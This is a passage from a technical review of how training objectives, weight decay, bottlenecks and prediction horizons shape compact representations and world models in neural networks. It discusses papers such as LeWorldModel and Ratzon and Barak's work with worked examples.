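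When only one function fits the data best, weight decay trades some accuracy for compactness. In the two-layer example with strengths 10 and 1, if the loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, each mode's learned strength is 2λ below its true strength, or zero if the true strength is less than 2λ. With λ = 0.6, the network learns strengths of 8.8 and 0, dropping the weak mode completely.

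With more than two matrices, the penalised loss can have several local minima of different rank, and ordinary gradient descent may settle in one whose rank is unnecessarily high. According to the 2023 analysis that gives the formula, the noise in stochastic gradient descent lets a network jump from a high-rank minimum to a low-rank one, but not back.

Classifiers trained with cross-entropy have a similar bias even without weight decay. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained deep linear networks to predict an agent's next position from its present position and action. They draw on an earlier result that such training converges to the weights with the smallest sum of squares that score the correct class at least 1 above every other. The exponent 2/L therefore applies here too. In their experiments, deeper networks had a lower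 effective rank but also a smaller margin, the amount by which the correct class outscores the next highest. The compression did not reduce accuracy on the training examples. How far ahead the network has to predict determines whether the few remaining directions correspond to the agent's position.

The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) considers a stack of linear layers followed by one ReLU layer. Weight decay penalises the singular values of the combined linear part with exponent 2/(L − 1), which favours functions that depend on only a few directions in the input. However, *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) gives an example in which the penalty is lower for a function whose ReLU units respond to different directions than for one whose units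 all respond to the same direction. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) studies the penalty when every layer is nonlinear and uses it to define a notion of rank for nonlinear functions.

### When a constant is the best prediction

All the networks so far predict a fixed target, such as the next symbol or a label. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network helps to create its own target. An encoder turns each observation, such as a video frame, into a representation z. A predictor then uses the current representation and the agent's action to predict the next representation, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual ones:

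loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

Predicting the representations of frames avoids having to predict every pixel, and it has become a common way to train world models for robots. But if the encoder gives every frame the same representation, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero. Less extreme changes also lower the loss. If the encoder halves all its outputs and the predictor adjusts, the loss falls to a quarter, although the outputs carry as much information as before.

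Representation collapse is a failure in which the encoder gives every frame the same output, which is the most extreme compression possible. When a network predicts its own representations, collapse gives the lowest possible loss. It doesn't require a meaningful target, because a constant prediction is correct even when the frames are in random order. Collapse cannot occur in the same way when a network predicts raw data, because the data vary regardless of the encoder.

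Researchers have several remedies, most of which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, compare:

- *A slowly changing target.* A second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the main encoder's, produces the target. A stop-gradient prevents training from adjusting this second encoder to lower the loss. Maes and colleagues note that the method does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective.
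- *Penalties on variance and covariance.* These require each dimension to keep some spread and discourage different dimensions from carrying the same signal.
- *A frozen encoder.* An encoder trained beforehand on other images cannot collapse, but the world model is then limited to whatever that encoder represents.
- *A target distribution.* LeWorldModel pushes its 192-dimensional representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and penalises departures from a Gaussian along each.

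*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) requires the representation to contain enough information to recover the agent's actions. A constant representation would not contain this information. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), the network has to distinguish the true future state from other candidates. A constant encoder would give all the candidates the same probability, so with eight candidates its loss would be 3 bits per prediction.

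According to a theorem in *VJEPA* (2026), a constant representation cannot be optimal for a probabilistic version of the architecture if different inputs have different targets. The paper concludes that the predictive objective itself prevents collapse, but the theorem's assumption fails if the encoder that produces the targets also collapses. The result explains why varied targets are enough to keep the other encoder from collapsing, but not what keeps the targets varied.

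The remedy in LeWorldModel works against compact activity, because a Gaussian with equal variance in 192 directions has a participation ratio of 192, the highest possible. This may be a disadvantage in a simple world. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel did better than two rival models in a block-pushing task called Push-T, but worse than both in Two-Room, where an agent only moves around a plane. They suggest that Two-Room has so few hidden variables that it is hard to match a high-dimensional Gaussian, but they did not test this explanation separately.

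LeWorldModel nevertheless represents a good deal of physics. In Push-T, a linear probe's predictions of the block's position had a correlation of 0.986 with the true position, and its predictions of the block's angle had a correlation of 0.902 with the true angle. The model's prediction error also jumped when objects teleported, but rose less, and not significantly, when they changed colour. These results come from a network whose training actively prevented it from becoming too compact.

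### One point per class

A milder collapse occurs in ordinary classifiers. In neural collapse, the last hidden layer gives nearly the same activity to all training inputs with the same label, and the resulting points, one for each class, are equally far apart. K such points span K − 1 dimensions, so three classes form a triangle in a plane and ten classes occupy nine dimensions, even if the images within each class vary in hundreds of ways.

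The merging does not increase training loss, because differences within a class do not help to predict the label. A network that gives every dog the same activity can label dogs perfectly while losing all information about their breed, posture and surroundings. The arrangement does not depend on what the members of a class have in common. If we assigned labels to photographs at random, a network with enough capacity to memorise them could in principle reach the same arrangement, with the same K − 1 dimensions.

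In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues offer a more general explanation of such compactness. They propose that training tends to align a layer's activity, the weights that act on it and the gradients that reach it, so that all three vary in the same directions and in the same proportions. In their proof, the alignment comes from a balance between gradient noise and a pressure to keep the weights small, and neither is enough alone. They hypothesize that the alignment holds in most hidden layers, though not always, and predict power-law relations where it fails.

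Alignment between activity and gradients would explain the limit of K − 1 dimensions. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the K class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. These differences add up to zero, so they occupy at most K − 1 dimensions, and so do the gradients that reach the last hidden layer. If the activity varies in the same directions as the gradients, it also has at most K − 1 dimensions.

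This mechanism is of limited use in explaining compression in networks that predict sequences. A language model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its layers have units, so limiting activity to one fewer dimension than the number of tokens has no effect. In Ratzon and Barak's task, where each position is a class, neural collapse would put the positions equally far apart. When their networks had to predict far ahead, the activity instead arranged the positions in order along a line. This arrangement was more compact than neural collapse requires, and its shape came from the environment.

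### Simple rules and small datasets

Another argument for cheap compression concerns the rule that a network learns, not its activity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply the principle of minimum description length to classifiers. They imagine a learner that picks the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per example

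N is the number of training examples, and the excess is the extra code length from using this rule instead of the true probabilities. When N is small, a simple rule gives a shorter total code. As N grows, a more accurate but complicated rule eventually saves enough bits on the examples to offset its longer description. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The complex rule gives a shorter total code after 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples.

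Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch in this way on the task of classifying images of handwritten digits as small or large. The digit's shape determined the correct answer, up to some noise. In one test, the digit's colour also correlated with the answer, which gave the network a simple but unreliable cue. In another, each image contained a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks predicted the answer well within the training environments, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them.

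They trained a new network at each of many dataset sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. In one test, networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. In the other, the networks switched from shape to the watermark as the dataset grew. Making the colour less reliable moved the switch to shape to a smaller dataset size, and adding more watermarks to the bank moved the switch to the watermark to a larger one. Across the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

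Part of this agreement follows from how Marty and colleagues measured a rule's description. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss on new examples as the training set grew. A "simple" rule is therefore one that a network learns from few examples, so it is not very surprising that networks also rely on the simpler feature when several are informative and the dataset is small. The theory's more substantial success is predicting when the other feature will take over. Marty and colleagues also acknowledge that their idealised learner drops one feature for another at once, while real networks blend the two for a while.

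In the watermark test, additional examples from the same environments made the networks rely more on a cue that would fail elsewhere, so more data does not always lead to a better model of the world. As with the lamp and the heater, the networks needed examples in which the two cues disagreed.

### The cost of keeping the right variables

Compressing by discarding information is easy, but discarding only the irrelevant variables requires data, or an objective, that distinguishes them from the relevant ones.

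If the penalty on stored information is too high, a network discards distinctions that help prediction. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* offers a simple check for this. If the previous and current representations together predict better than the current one alone, the current one has discarded too much.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AVL-JEPA* that LeWorldModel and similar systems can avoid collapse and preserve visual detail but still lose information about how actions change the world. The lighting and furniture in a video are easy to predict because they hardly change from frame to frame. A representation could therefore record them in many dimensions yet lead to almost the same prediction whether a block is pushed left or right. Penalties on the overall distribution of representations cannot detect this problem, because varied scenery is enough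 to produce the required spread.

Their remedy adds a small network that has to recover the agent's action from the change in the representation. After that, they train the model for longer on slightly noisy images. In Two-Room, the correlation between the predicted and actual differences among actions rose from 0.35 to 0.53. They also measured how often each model reached its goal when the images were noisy:

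| Task | LeWorldModel | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 15.3% | 81.5% |
| Two-Room | 65.7% | 88.7% |

Some of this improvement presumably comes from the practice with noisy images rather than from better knowledge of actions. Qiao and colleagues report results after the action stage alone, which help separate the two. In Push-T, that stage already made the model's comparisons among actions much more consistent between clean and noisy images, raising the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97. In Two-Room, it barely changed consistency (0.89 to 0.90) but nearly halved the loss from choosing worse actions under noise. Learning to recover actions therefore helped in both tasks, but it does not train the network to keep a variable that the agent's actions never affect, such as the movement of another vehicle.

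Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, ask how varied the data must be for a network to recover the hidden variables behind it. They assume that d hidden variables produce the observations, that each observation determines those variables exactly, and that the agent's actions affect how they change. Their objective rewards accurate prediction and discourages the network from discarding information by favouring high-entropy representations. Even a perfect solution might mix the variables together, but they prove that each learned coordinate matches exactly one hidden variable, up to a reversible rescaling, if the data include 2d + 1 actions (seven for three hidden variables) whose effects differ enough.

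Each action changes the variables in its own pattern, and a mixture of variables that fits one pattern will generally not fit the others. If every action had the same effect, different mixtures could explain the observations equally well. The theorem guarantees more than the definition of a world model used here requires, because that definition allows rotated coordinates. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation, but only for a particular Gaussian system. Their own guarantee is also limited. It applies only to a representation that has exactly d dimensions and reaches the lowest possible value of the objective, and real training may not reach that value.

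The two-input copying network shows the same dependence on data. When both inputs were equal in every example, weight decay favoured the averaging matrix, which loses the difference between them. That matrix would still fit perfectly after a million more such examples, but one example with unequal inputs, such as (1, 0), would expose the problem. The averaging matrix returns (0.5, 0.5), and only a matrix that uses a second direction can copy the input correctly.

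## What a bottleneck contributes

Training can make a network's activity compact without a narrow layer, but a narrow layer might still help the network predict unfamiliar data. Rajpal and Goodman call a bottleneck "necessary" for this in the abstract of *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks did generalise much better with the trained 10-unit layer than without it, though probably not because the layer was narrow.

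### New rotations and new systems

The networks trained on the same three systems as in *Invariance before structure*, and the first test again used new rotations of them. The second test used the chaotic Chen and Sprott A systems and the Lissajous curve, none of which appeared in training. Every sequence used the same readout, which was fixed after training.

Because some systems change faster than others, Rajpal and Goodman spaced the samples so that every signal's correlation with its own past took the same number of steps to fall below 1/e, or about 0.37. Fewer steps make the task harder. At 20 steps, networks with and without the 10-unit layer both fitted the training data, but only those with the layer predicted well in either test. The second test is cleaner because Rajpal and Goodman had tuned the reservoir's settings to do well on new rotations of the training systems.

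Networks with the layer predicted new systems about as well as new rotations of familiar ones, with a median ratio of the two errors slightly below 1. Among networks facing equally hard tasks, those that did better on new rotations did not tend to do better on new systems (a correlation of 0.028). Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the network has learned a solution that does not depend on any particular system.

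The general solution could be as simple as predicting that the signal will continue in a straight line, so that the next value is twice the current value minus the previous one. This rule works for any smooth signal in any rotation. For the Lissajous curve at 20 steps, its error without noise is about 0.8% of the amplitude for the fastest coordinate and less for the other two. A network that had learned the Lorenz equations should predict the Lorenz system better than an unfamiliar system, but familiarity makes no difference to the straight-line rule. In a closed loop, the rule would continue in the same direction forever, so it fails there, as Rajpal and Goodman's network does. This doesn't show that the network uses the rule, which performs badly on noisy signals. But a network could pass both tests without a model of any system, so the rule would be a useful baseline.

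### Why ten units did best

When Rajpal and Goodman varied the width of the trained layer, the error in both tests fell as the layer grew to ten units, the number of input dimensions, then rose slightly. One might have expected three units to be enough, since each system has three hidden variables.

Three units are too few because the same linear readout has to produce the outputs for every rotation. Its predictions all lie in one three-dimensional subspace of the ten-dimensional output space, while each new rotation puts the signal in a different subspace. If all rotations are equally likely, a fixed subspace of k dimensions contains on average k/10 of the signal's variance. A network with three units would therefore miss at least 70% of the variance on average, even if it encoded the hidden state perfectly. With five units it would miss at least 50%, and the limit disappears only at ten.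 The best width therefore depends on how many directions the outputs span across rotations, not on how many variables are needed to model the system. If every sequence had the same rotation, three units could be enough.

The activity of the 10-unit layer still has only about three dimensions, but they cannot be the same three for every rotation. If two rotations of the same trajectory produced identical activity, the readout would make identical predictions for them, although the correct answers differ. A layer that predicts well in this design therefore has to keep information about the rotation, even though Rajpal and Goodman describe the representation as rotation-invariant.

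They also compared the layer's activity with the true hidden state using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The similarity rose with width and, like accuracy, peaked at ten units. These two results are hardly independent. A 10-unit layer whose readout can produce all ten output directions holds only the predicted next input, in different coordinates. Within any one sequence, the input is a linear function of the hidden state, so accurate prediction guarantees high similarity when the comparison treats each sequence separately.

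### Self-prediction and error

Rajpal and Goodman also used a regression to find out which networks generalise best:

error = β₀ + β₁ × (self-prediction) + β₂ × (unit prediction) + (an offset for each system)

The two terms of Ψ are self-prediction and unit prediction, which is summed over single reservoir units. Some systems are easier to predict than others, so Rajpal and Goodman first divided each term by the corresponding value for the true system.

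Considered alone, higher unit prediction went with lower error, but among networks with the same self-prediction, it went with higher error, as noted earlier. A reversal like this can occur when two quantities tend to rise together. For example, suppose the error is 10 − 2a + b, and a and b are nearly equal in most networks. The error is then close to 10 − b, so a higher b seems to lower the error until the regression takes a into account.

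The result is hard to interpret because Rajpal and Goodman define unit prediction in two different ways. In the text, they describe it as how well single units predict the representation, but in the printed equation, they define it as each unit's information about *its own* next value. Training could not change the quantity in the equation, because the reservoir's weights are fixed. If the regression used that quantity, β₂ reflects differences between reservoirs and inputs, not how the trained layer distributes information. The later paper, *Invariance before structure*, uses the representation's next value instead.

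The regression also has no term for the spacing of the samples, which affects the error and both kinds of prediction. Dividing by the true system's values should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

### Is the bottleneck necessary?

The control removes the 10-unit layer, and with it both the bottleneck and the learned representation. According to Rajpal and Goodman, this layer is the only component that learns a representation. Without it, the network appears to be an ordinary reservoir computer, with a readout that ridge regression fits directly to the 500 units.

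The narrowness is unlikely to matter, because ten units do not restrict what this network can predict. The trained layer and the readout are both linear, so together they multiply the reservoir's activity Y by a single matrix:

prediction = W_out W_z Y + constant

W_z holds the weights of the trained layer and W_out those of the readout. Their product has 10 rows and 500 columns, like the weight matrix of a readout attached directly to the reservoir. The network with the layer can reproduce any such matrix A by having W_z equal A and W_out pass the ten values on unchanged. The networks with and without the layer can therefore make exactly the same predictions. The same is true of any wider layer, which fits the finding that widening it past ten units did little harm.

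The difference in generalisation must then come from how the two networks find their weights. Ridge regression finds the direct readout in a single calculation. It uses any combination of the 500 units that lowers the error on the training sequences, including combinations that work only for those rotations. Backpropagation starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps for 100 epochs, so it may stop before it reaches such combinations. The penalty on large weights could also matter, because a readout from 500 units may need a stronger penalty than one from ten, and Rajpal and Goodman report one set of tuned hyperparameters for all their experiments.

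Useful further controls would be to tune the penalty separately for the direct readout, to train that readout in small steps, or to train a layer with 500 units, which would keep the learning but remove the narrowness. Every training run begins with roughly the opposite case, a narrow layer without learning, whose ten units are random mixtures of the reservoir's units. The error fell during training, so the narrow layer alone was not enough to reach the final error.

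Rajpal and Goodman are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract, leaving open whether a network could generalise to new systems without a compressed representation. Their comparison does show that adding a trained layer made this reservoir generalise.

### Value estimates in a few dimensions

An experiment in reinforcement learning separates narrowness from learning more cleanly. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, studied agents that estimate value, meaning the total reward they can expect from their present situation. A trainable encoder turns each observation into a list z of 128 to 512 features, depending on the task. A fixed matrix B then reduces the features to k numbers:

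h = Bᵀz

The columns of B are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Todorov and Sabatelli chose them at random and never trained them. The parts of the network that estimate value and choose actions received only h. The agents without a bottleneck had the same kind of trainable encoder, so they could still learn a representation.

Two dimensions were enough to match those agents in two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link pendulum called Acrobot. In MinAtar, a set of simplified video games, one to three dimensions were generally enough. Harder tasks needed more. The table gives, for each one, a width that was too small and a width that matched the agents without a bottleneck:

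| Task | Encoder features | Too narrow | Wide enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk (Atari) | 512 | 1 | 2 |
| Battle Zone (Atari) | 512 | 4 | 8 |
| Name This Game (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Phoenix and Q*bert (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 128 |
| Reacher (simulated arm) | 256 | 2 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated runner) | 256 | 4 | 14 |
| Pusher (simulated arm) | 256 | 2 | 16 |
| Humanoid (simulated body) | 256 | 6 | 18 |

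The smallest sufficient width may lie anywhere between the two. Widening the encoder did not help much when the bottleneck stayed the same. In Humanoid with k = 8, agents learned about equally well across a wide range of encoder widths, though those with 1,024 features did slightly worse.

The bottleneck was not necessary in any of these tasks, because the agents without one learned well. Todorov and Sabatelli had also tuned the hyperparameters for those agents, so the comparison is fair. The bottleneck slightly improved results in Reacher and gave a modest improvement when one agent learned ten robot tasks at once through 24 shared dimensions. Todorov and Sabatelli regard this second gain as a side effect of restricting the network, which may reduce interference between tasks.

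Sharing dimensions between tasks could explain such a gain. If ten tasks each needed three separate dimensions, they would need 30 in total, so a layer with 24 would force some tasks to overlap. Todorov and Sabatelli did not measure how much the tasks overlapped, so it is unclear whether sharing produced the improvement.

The small widths are also weak evidence of how many variables the environment has. Acrobot has four, the angles and speeds of its two links, and a two-dimensional layer cannot smoothly encode four independent variables without losing information. The agent does not need all four at the bottleneck, because the encoder receives the pendulum's full state at every step and can estimate how good that state is before the bottleneck. With two or three dimensions, the activity lay close to a thin, low-dimensional shape, and the estimated value changed smoothly along it. Todorov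 and Sabatelli note that its axes did not correspond to meaningful features of the environment.

Their theorem supports the same reading. It assumes that the correct values are a linear function of some set of features φ(s) of the situation s:

V*(s) = Θφ(s)

If the matrix Θ has rank r, a bottleneck with k ≥ r dimensions can represent the values exactly. The rank cannot exceed the number of outputs, so if the network outputs a single value per situation, Θ has one row and rank at most 1, however complicated the environment is. Todorov and Sabatelli treat success with a small k as evidence that the values have a simple linear structure in the features the network learns. They may be right, but a powerful encoder can create this structure by computing the value itself and passing it on as one feature.

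A fixed bottleneck worked better in practice than a trainable one in some cases. In the Atari game Phoenix, agents with a large trainable projection could fail completely, with a sharp drop in the effective number of dimensions. Agents with a fixed projection of the same size learned reliably. In Humanoid, the trainable projection was slightly better at small widths and no different at large ones.

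### A bottleneck in the memory

An agent can rely on a value estimate that leaves out most of the environment if it can observe the environment again at the next step. An agent that must remember its position cannot discard as much. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to move along a track 200 units long and stop between positions 95 and 105 for a reward. The agent's speed varied randomly from step to step. In half the training trials a cue marked the reward zone, and in the rest the agent had to work out its position by adding up its speeds.

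Hawes and Nolan focus on an agent with 512 recurrent units. The two directions with the most variance in the units' activity tracked the agent's location. When Hawes and Nolan held these directions at values for a place far from the reward, the agent never stopped. When they used values for a place just before or inside the reward zone, it stopped all along the track. This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour depended on a compact model of position.

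The connections behind this activity were much less compact. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix of recurrent weights as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term reads one number from the previous activity (through v) and writes it back along one direction (u). If we keep only the first five terms, everything that the network remembers from one step to the next has to pass through five numbers. Reducing the rank of W is therefore equivalent to placing a bottleneck inside the network's memory.

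With five terms, the agent collected over 75% of the reward at familiar speeds, but it needed at least 224 to collect over 99%. New speeds were harder, and at half the agent's usual speed, a version with 128 terms earned no reward on trials without a cue.

Hawes and Nolan traced the problem to error correction. A sudden change in speed pushed the location estimate off course in both the full network and a network with only two terms, but only the full network corrected it at the next step. The many weak terms each contribute a little to this correction. When Hawes and Nolan removed the weak terms' influence on the two strongest terms, the agent earned no reward on uncued trials at half speed. Weak directions in the activity could also matter. The sixth-strongest direction accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it at zero reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%.

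A similar pattern appeared in a two-dimensional maze. With 64 terms, the agent collected as much reward as the full network, but it took less efficient routes and its activity represented its location less accurately, so measuring reward alone would not have revealed the damage.

Hawes and Nolan reduced the rank after training, when the strong and weak terms had already adapted to each other. Their results show that these networks rely on high-rank connections, but they don't show that the task requires them. A network limited to five terms from the start might have learned another way to correct its errors.

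These results are compatible with the benefit Rajpal and Goodman found, because their 10-unit layer is outside the memory. Its output never returns to the reservoir, so the 500 units keep their full recurrent connections regardless of the layer's width. How much harm a bottleneck does depends on whether it restricts the network's memory or only its output.

### What the width leaves to the objective

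A bottleneck limits how many independent numbers can pass through it, so tasks that together need more than that have to share them. The training objective determines which numbers pass. For example, a two-unit layer in an Acrobot agent can specialise in representing value. If the same layer had to predict the pendulum's next angles and speeds, training would favour the directions that most reduce prediction error, which may not be the ones that matter for reward.

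Rajpal and Goodman's controls with the wrong target still had the ten-unit layer, but Ψ never recovered. In Todorov and Sabatelli's agents, even the projection to two dimensions is random, so anything meaningful in those dimensions comes from the rewards that trained the encoder.

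## How the prediction task decides whether compression follows the world

Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, trained a small network on a card game with a hidden map. The map is a five-by-five grid, and each square has its own random set of five cards. At each step the player moves one square north, south, east or west, or stays put. The network receives the current cards and the move, and has to predict the next cards. Cards on neighbouring squares are no more alike than cards on distant ones, so the cards alone don't reveal the grid.

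The network learned the grid rather than memorising a separate fact for each of the 125 combinations of cards and move. When Recanatesi and colleagues plotted the hidden layer's activity along its two directions of greatest variance, the combinations formed a lattice, ordered by the square the network was predicting.

Their explanation is that the network gives the same hidden activity to every combination that leads to the same square. For example, moving north from square s gives the same result as staying on the square above it, s′. Before the unit's nonlinearity, the activity is the sum of a vector for the square and a vector for the move, so

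w(s) + w(north) = w(s′) + w(stay)

and therefore w(s′) − w(s) = w(north) − w(stay). The right-hand side is the same for every square, so a step north always shifts the activity by the same amount, and the squares fall on a regular grid. The argument depends on the network merging combinations that share an answer. This happened in all their simulations, although accurate prediction does not require it.

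Recanatesi and colleagues also trained a recurrent network with 500 units to predict what an agent would sense next as it wandered around a square arena. Five sensors measured the distance and colour of the walls. As training progressed, the agent's position became easier to read from the directions in which the network's activity varied most. Networks trained to reproduce the current sensor readings did not develop such a map of the agent's position.

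Whether the network became more compact as it learned the map depends on the measure. Its participation ratio rose during training, which on its own would suggest that the network expanded. Its intrinsic dimension stayed level or fell, and ended lower than in networks that did not predict. By the end of training, the participation ratio was about 3.5 times the intrinsic dimension.

### A line of states

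Ratzon and Barak point out that this work did not examine when prediction fails to produce a map, so they simplified the game to a line of S states to find out. The network receives a state s and an action a, any whole number from −A to A, and predicts the resulting state, s + a. The size of the largest jump, A, is the measure of the prediction horizon here. They leave out combinations that would run off the end of the line. Each state and action is one-hot, meaning a list of zeros with a single 1, so all states are equally different from each other in the input and any order among them has to come from learning.

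A network can solve this task with a single varying number, u = s + a. It gives each candidate state j the score

score(j) = ju − j²/2

which is highest when j = u. If u is 7, for example, states 6, 7 and 8 score 24, 24.5 and 24. The rule works for any number of states and any horizon. It is therefore available to short-horizon networks too, along with infinitely many other solutions that are just as accurate on the training data.

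Ratzon and Barak trained deep linear networks with cross-entropy for many values of S and A. With a short horizon, the networks solved the task, but the activity of the last hidden layer spread over many dimensions and did not order the states. With a long horizon, the activity collapsed onto an ordered line. The horizon needed for most of this collapse grew in proportion to S, so a ten-state jump may be long on a line of 20 states but short on a line of 1,000. This might be why one-step prediction was enough in the card game, where one step crosses a fifth of the grid.

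Ratzon and Barak measured how well the direction of greatest variance in network activity matched the state. A linear probe would be a poor test of what these networks learned, because the resulting position, s + a, is already a linear function of the one-hot input. In long-horizon networks, position is the main source of variance in the activity.

### Why a longer horizon favours the line

The low-rank bias described earlier pushes deep networks to use few directions, but it does not determine which ones. To find out what does, Ratzon and Barak examined the least-squares solution, the matrix that predicts the one-hot next state with the smallest squared error. This matrix shows which linear patterns are strong in the data, although training with cross-entropy does not converge to it.

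The mathematics is simplest if the two ends of the line join to form a ring. From any state, the 2A + 1 actions lead equally often to the 2A + 1 nearest states, including the state itself. Apart from a constant, the least-squares matrix spreads its prediction evenly over these states, so it acts like a blur, weakening fine patterns more than coarse ones.

With 100 states and A = 1, a wave with one cycle around the ring keeps 99.9% of its strength, and a wave with ten cycles keeps 87%. With A = 25, they keep 62% and 2%. The one-cycle wave has a sine and a cosine form, which together place the states in order around a circle. A longer horizon weakens this map, but it weakens the finer patterns much more, so the map becomes dominant.

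For the ring, Ratzon and Barak derived a formula for the effective dimension of the part of the matrix that acts on the state:

PR = S³ / [(2A + 1)(S² + 2AS + S − 4A² − 4A − 1)]

The formula is an approximation, because it adds up the strengths of the patterns with their signs. Some are negative at long horizons and cancel positive ones, which makes the result too low. Applying the participation ratio to the squared strengths avoids the problem. For 100 states, the two methods give:

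| Horizon A | Ratzon and Barak's formula | From squared strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 47 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Both show a steep fall. On a larger ring, the dimension grows in proportion to S if A stays fixed, but hardly changes if A grows with S. This agrees with the finding that the necessary horizon is proportional to the size of the environment.

Ratzon and Barak could not prove the corresponding result for the straight line, but when they computed the dimension numerically, it fell in a similar way. A linear network cannot solve the task on a ring, so they had to check the formula's relevance with nonlinear networks, which showed the same trend. They do not explain why the dominant direction is so orderly.

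Depth makes a network concentrate on the few directions that a long prediction horizon makes especially useful. When Ratzon and Barak kept only the strongest directions of each trained network's overall matrix, they found that ten-layer networks relied on these directions more than one-layer networks did.

The effect does not require large jumps. In another experiment, a linear recurrent network received its starting state in a 30-state corridor once, and then only moves of one step or none. It had to output its position after every move. Position became the leading direction only when the sequences were long.

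### Rooms, digits and trees

In a more realistic version, an agent moves along a line that passes through four rooms. Its 20 sensor readings change smoothly within a room and jump at each boundary. Ratzon and Barak trained nonlinear networks with five hidden layers to predict the readings after a move. When the moves were small, the networks' activity mirrored the similarities among the readings, and the rooms remained separate. When the moves were large, the activity joined the rooms into one continuous curve. The readings on either side of a boundary do not resemble each other, so the networks must have learned from the moves that the two sides are adjacent.

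Other networks learned two separate lines at once, each with its own codes for states and actions. With a long horizon, the networks used the same directions for both lines and matched corresponding positions. Since the two lines share no codes, the match apparently comes from the preference for few directions. This match could help a network apply what it learned in one environment to the other, but it could also cause errors if the environments differ in a way the training data do not show.

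Ratzon and Barak also used images of handwritten digits. A network received one digit and a number to add or subtract, and had to generate an image of the result. They withheld some combinations of digit and action from training and trained 300 networks for each horizon. On average, networks with longer horizons had fewer effective dimensions and did better on the withheld combinations, and the correct result was easier to read linearly from their activity. The individual results varied widely, even after Ratzon and Barak excluded networks that generated poor images.

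More varied training data could also explain the better accuracy, apart from compactness. With a longer horizon, the data contain more ways to reach each digit. With A = 1, a 4 can come only from a 3, a 4 or a 5, but with A = 9 it can come from any digit. This variety might help the network with new combinations whatever the shape of its activity.

An intermediate prediction horizon can work better than a long one. Ratzon and Barak trained predictive coding networks, which learn from prediction errors computed locally in each layer, on a line of 30 states. All the networks reached 100% accuracy in training. As the horizon increased, their effective dimension fell until the horizon was about half the length of the line, then rose. Ratzon and Barak found an optimal intermediate horizon in several settings but do not explain it.

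They also tested a binary tree, in which an agent can move up or down one of two branches. A tree does not fit naturally into a few straight directions, so they measured accuracy on withheld pairs of starting points and destinations instead of compactness. Longer paths and deeper networks both improved accuracy. This suggests that a long horizon also helps in worlds that aren't shaped like a line, but it does not show that the networks became compact.

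### What the targets can tell apart

The horizon is only one part of the choice of what a network has to predict. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic state recovery through prediction*, work out how much of a system's state any set of prediction targets can guarantee. They define a state by the readings that every possible measurement would give. Let L be the largest error in the best prediction of the target readings from a representation, and R the largest error in recovering all the readings from it. They prove that

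L ≤ R ≤ ω(2L)

where ω(r) is the greatest possible difference between two states whose target readings differ by at most r.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, x and y, which each range from 0 to 1, and every target depends only on x. A representation that keeps x and discards y predicts the targets perfectly, so L is 0. But states with the same x can differ by as much as 1 in y, so ω(0) is 1. The best guess for y is 0.5, which may be wrong by as much as 0.5, so R is 0.5. Predicting the same targets for longer or from more data would not recover y, but adding a target that depends on y would.

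Like Dalla Riva's formula, the theorem limits how much information a good predictor can lose but does not make the representation compact. On the line of states, one of the actions is to stay put even when A = 1, and the correct answer is then the state itself. An accurate short-horizon network therefore already distinguishes every state. A longer horizon changes how the network arranges information about its position without making it keep more.

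A transformer can predict every next token accurately without holding the full state at any one position. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) address this by adding a training target that requires a small extra network to predict the transformer's next final-layer activity from its current activity and the next token.

They prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, the activity at each position contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. The current activity gives the probabilities of the next token. Together with that token, it also gives the next activity, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. Predicting one step ahead is enough because the network predicts its own next activity, which has to support all the later predictions.

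This proof does not require compactness either, but Teoh and colleagues report more compact representations in their experiments, so the added target may favour compactness in practice.

### Predicting several tokens ahead

A more direct way to lengthen a language model's horizon is to train it to predict several future tokens at once. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on route planning. The transformers received a start and a goal in a 100-node network and had to produce a route one move at a time. During training, they predicted the next K moves, with K from 1 to 4. Zhong and colleagues used both random graphs and graphs that resemble city streets.

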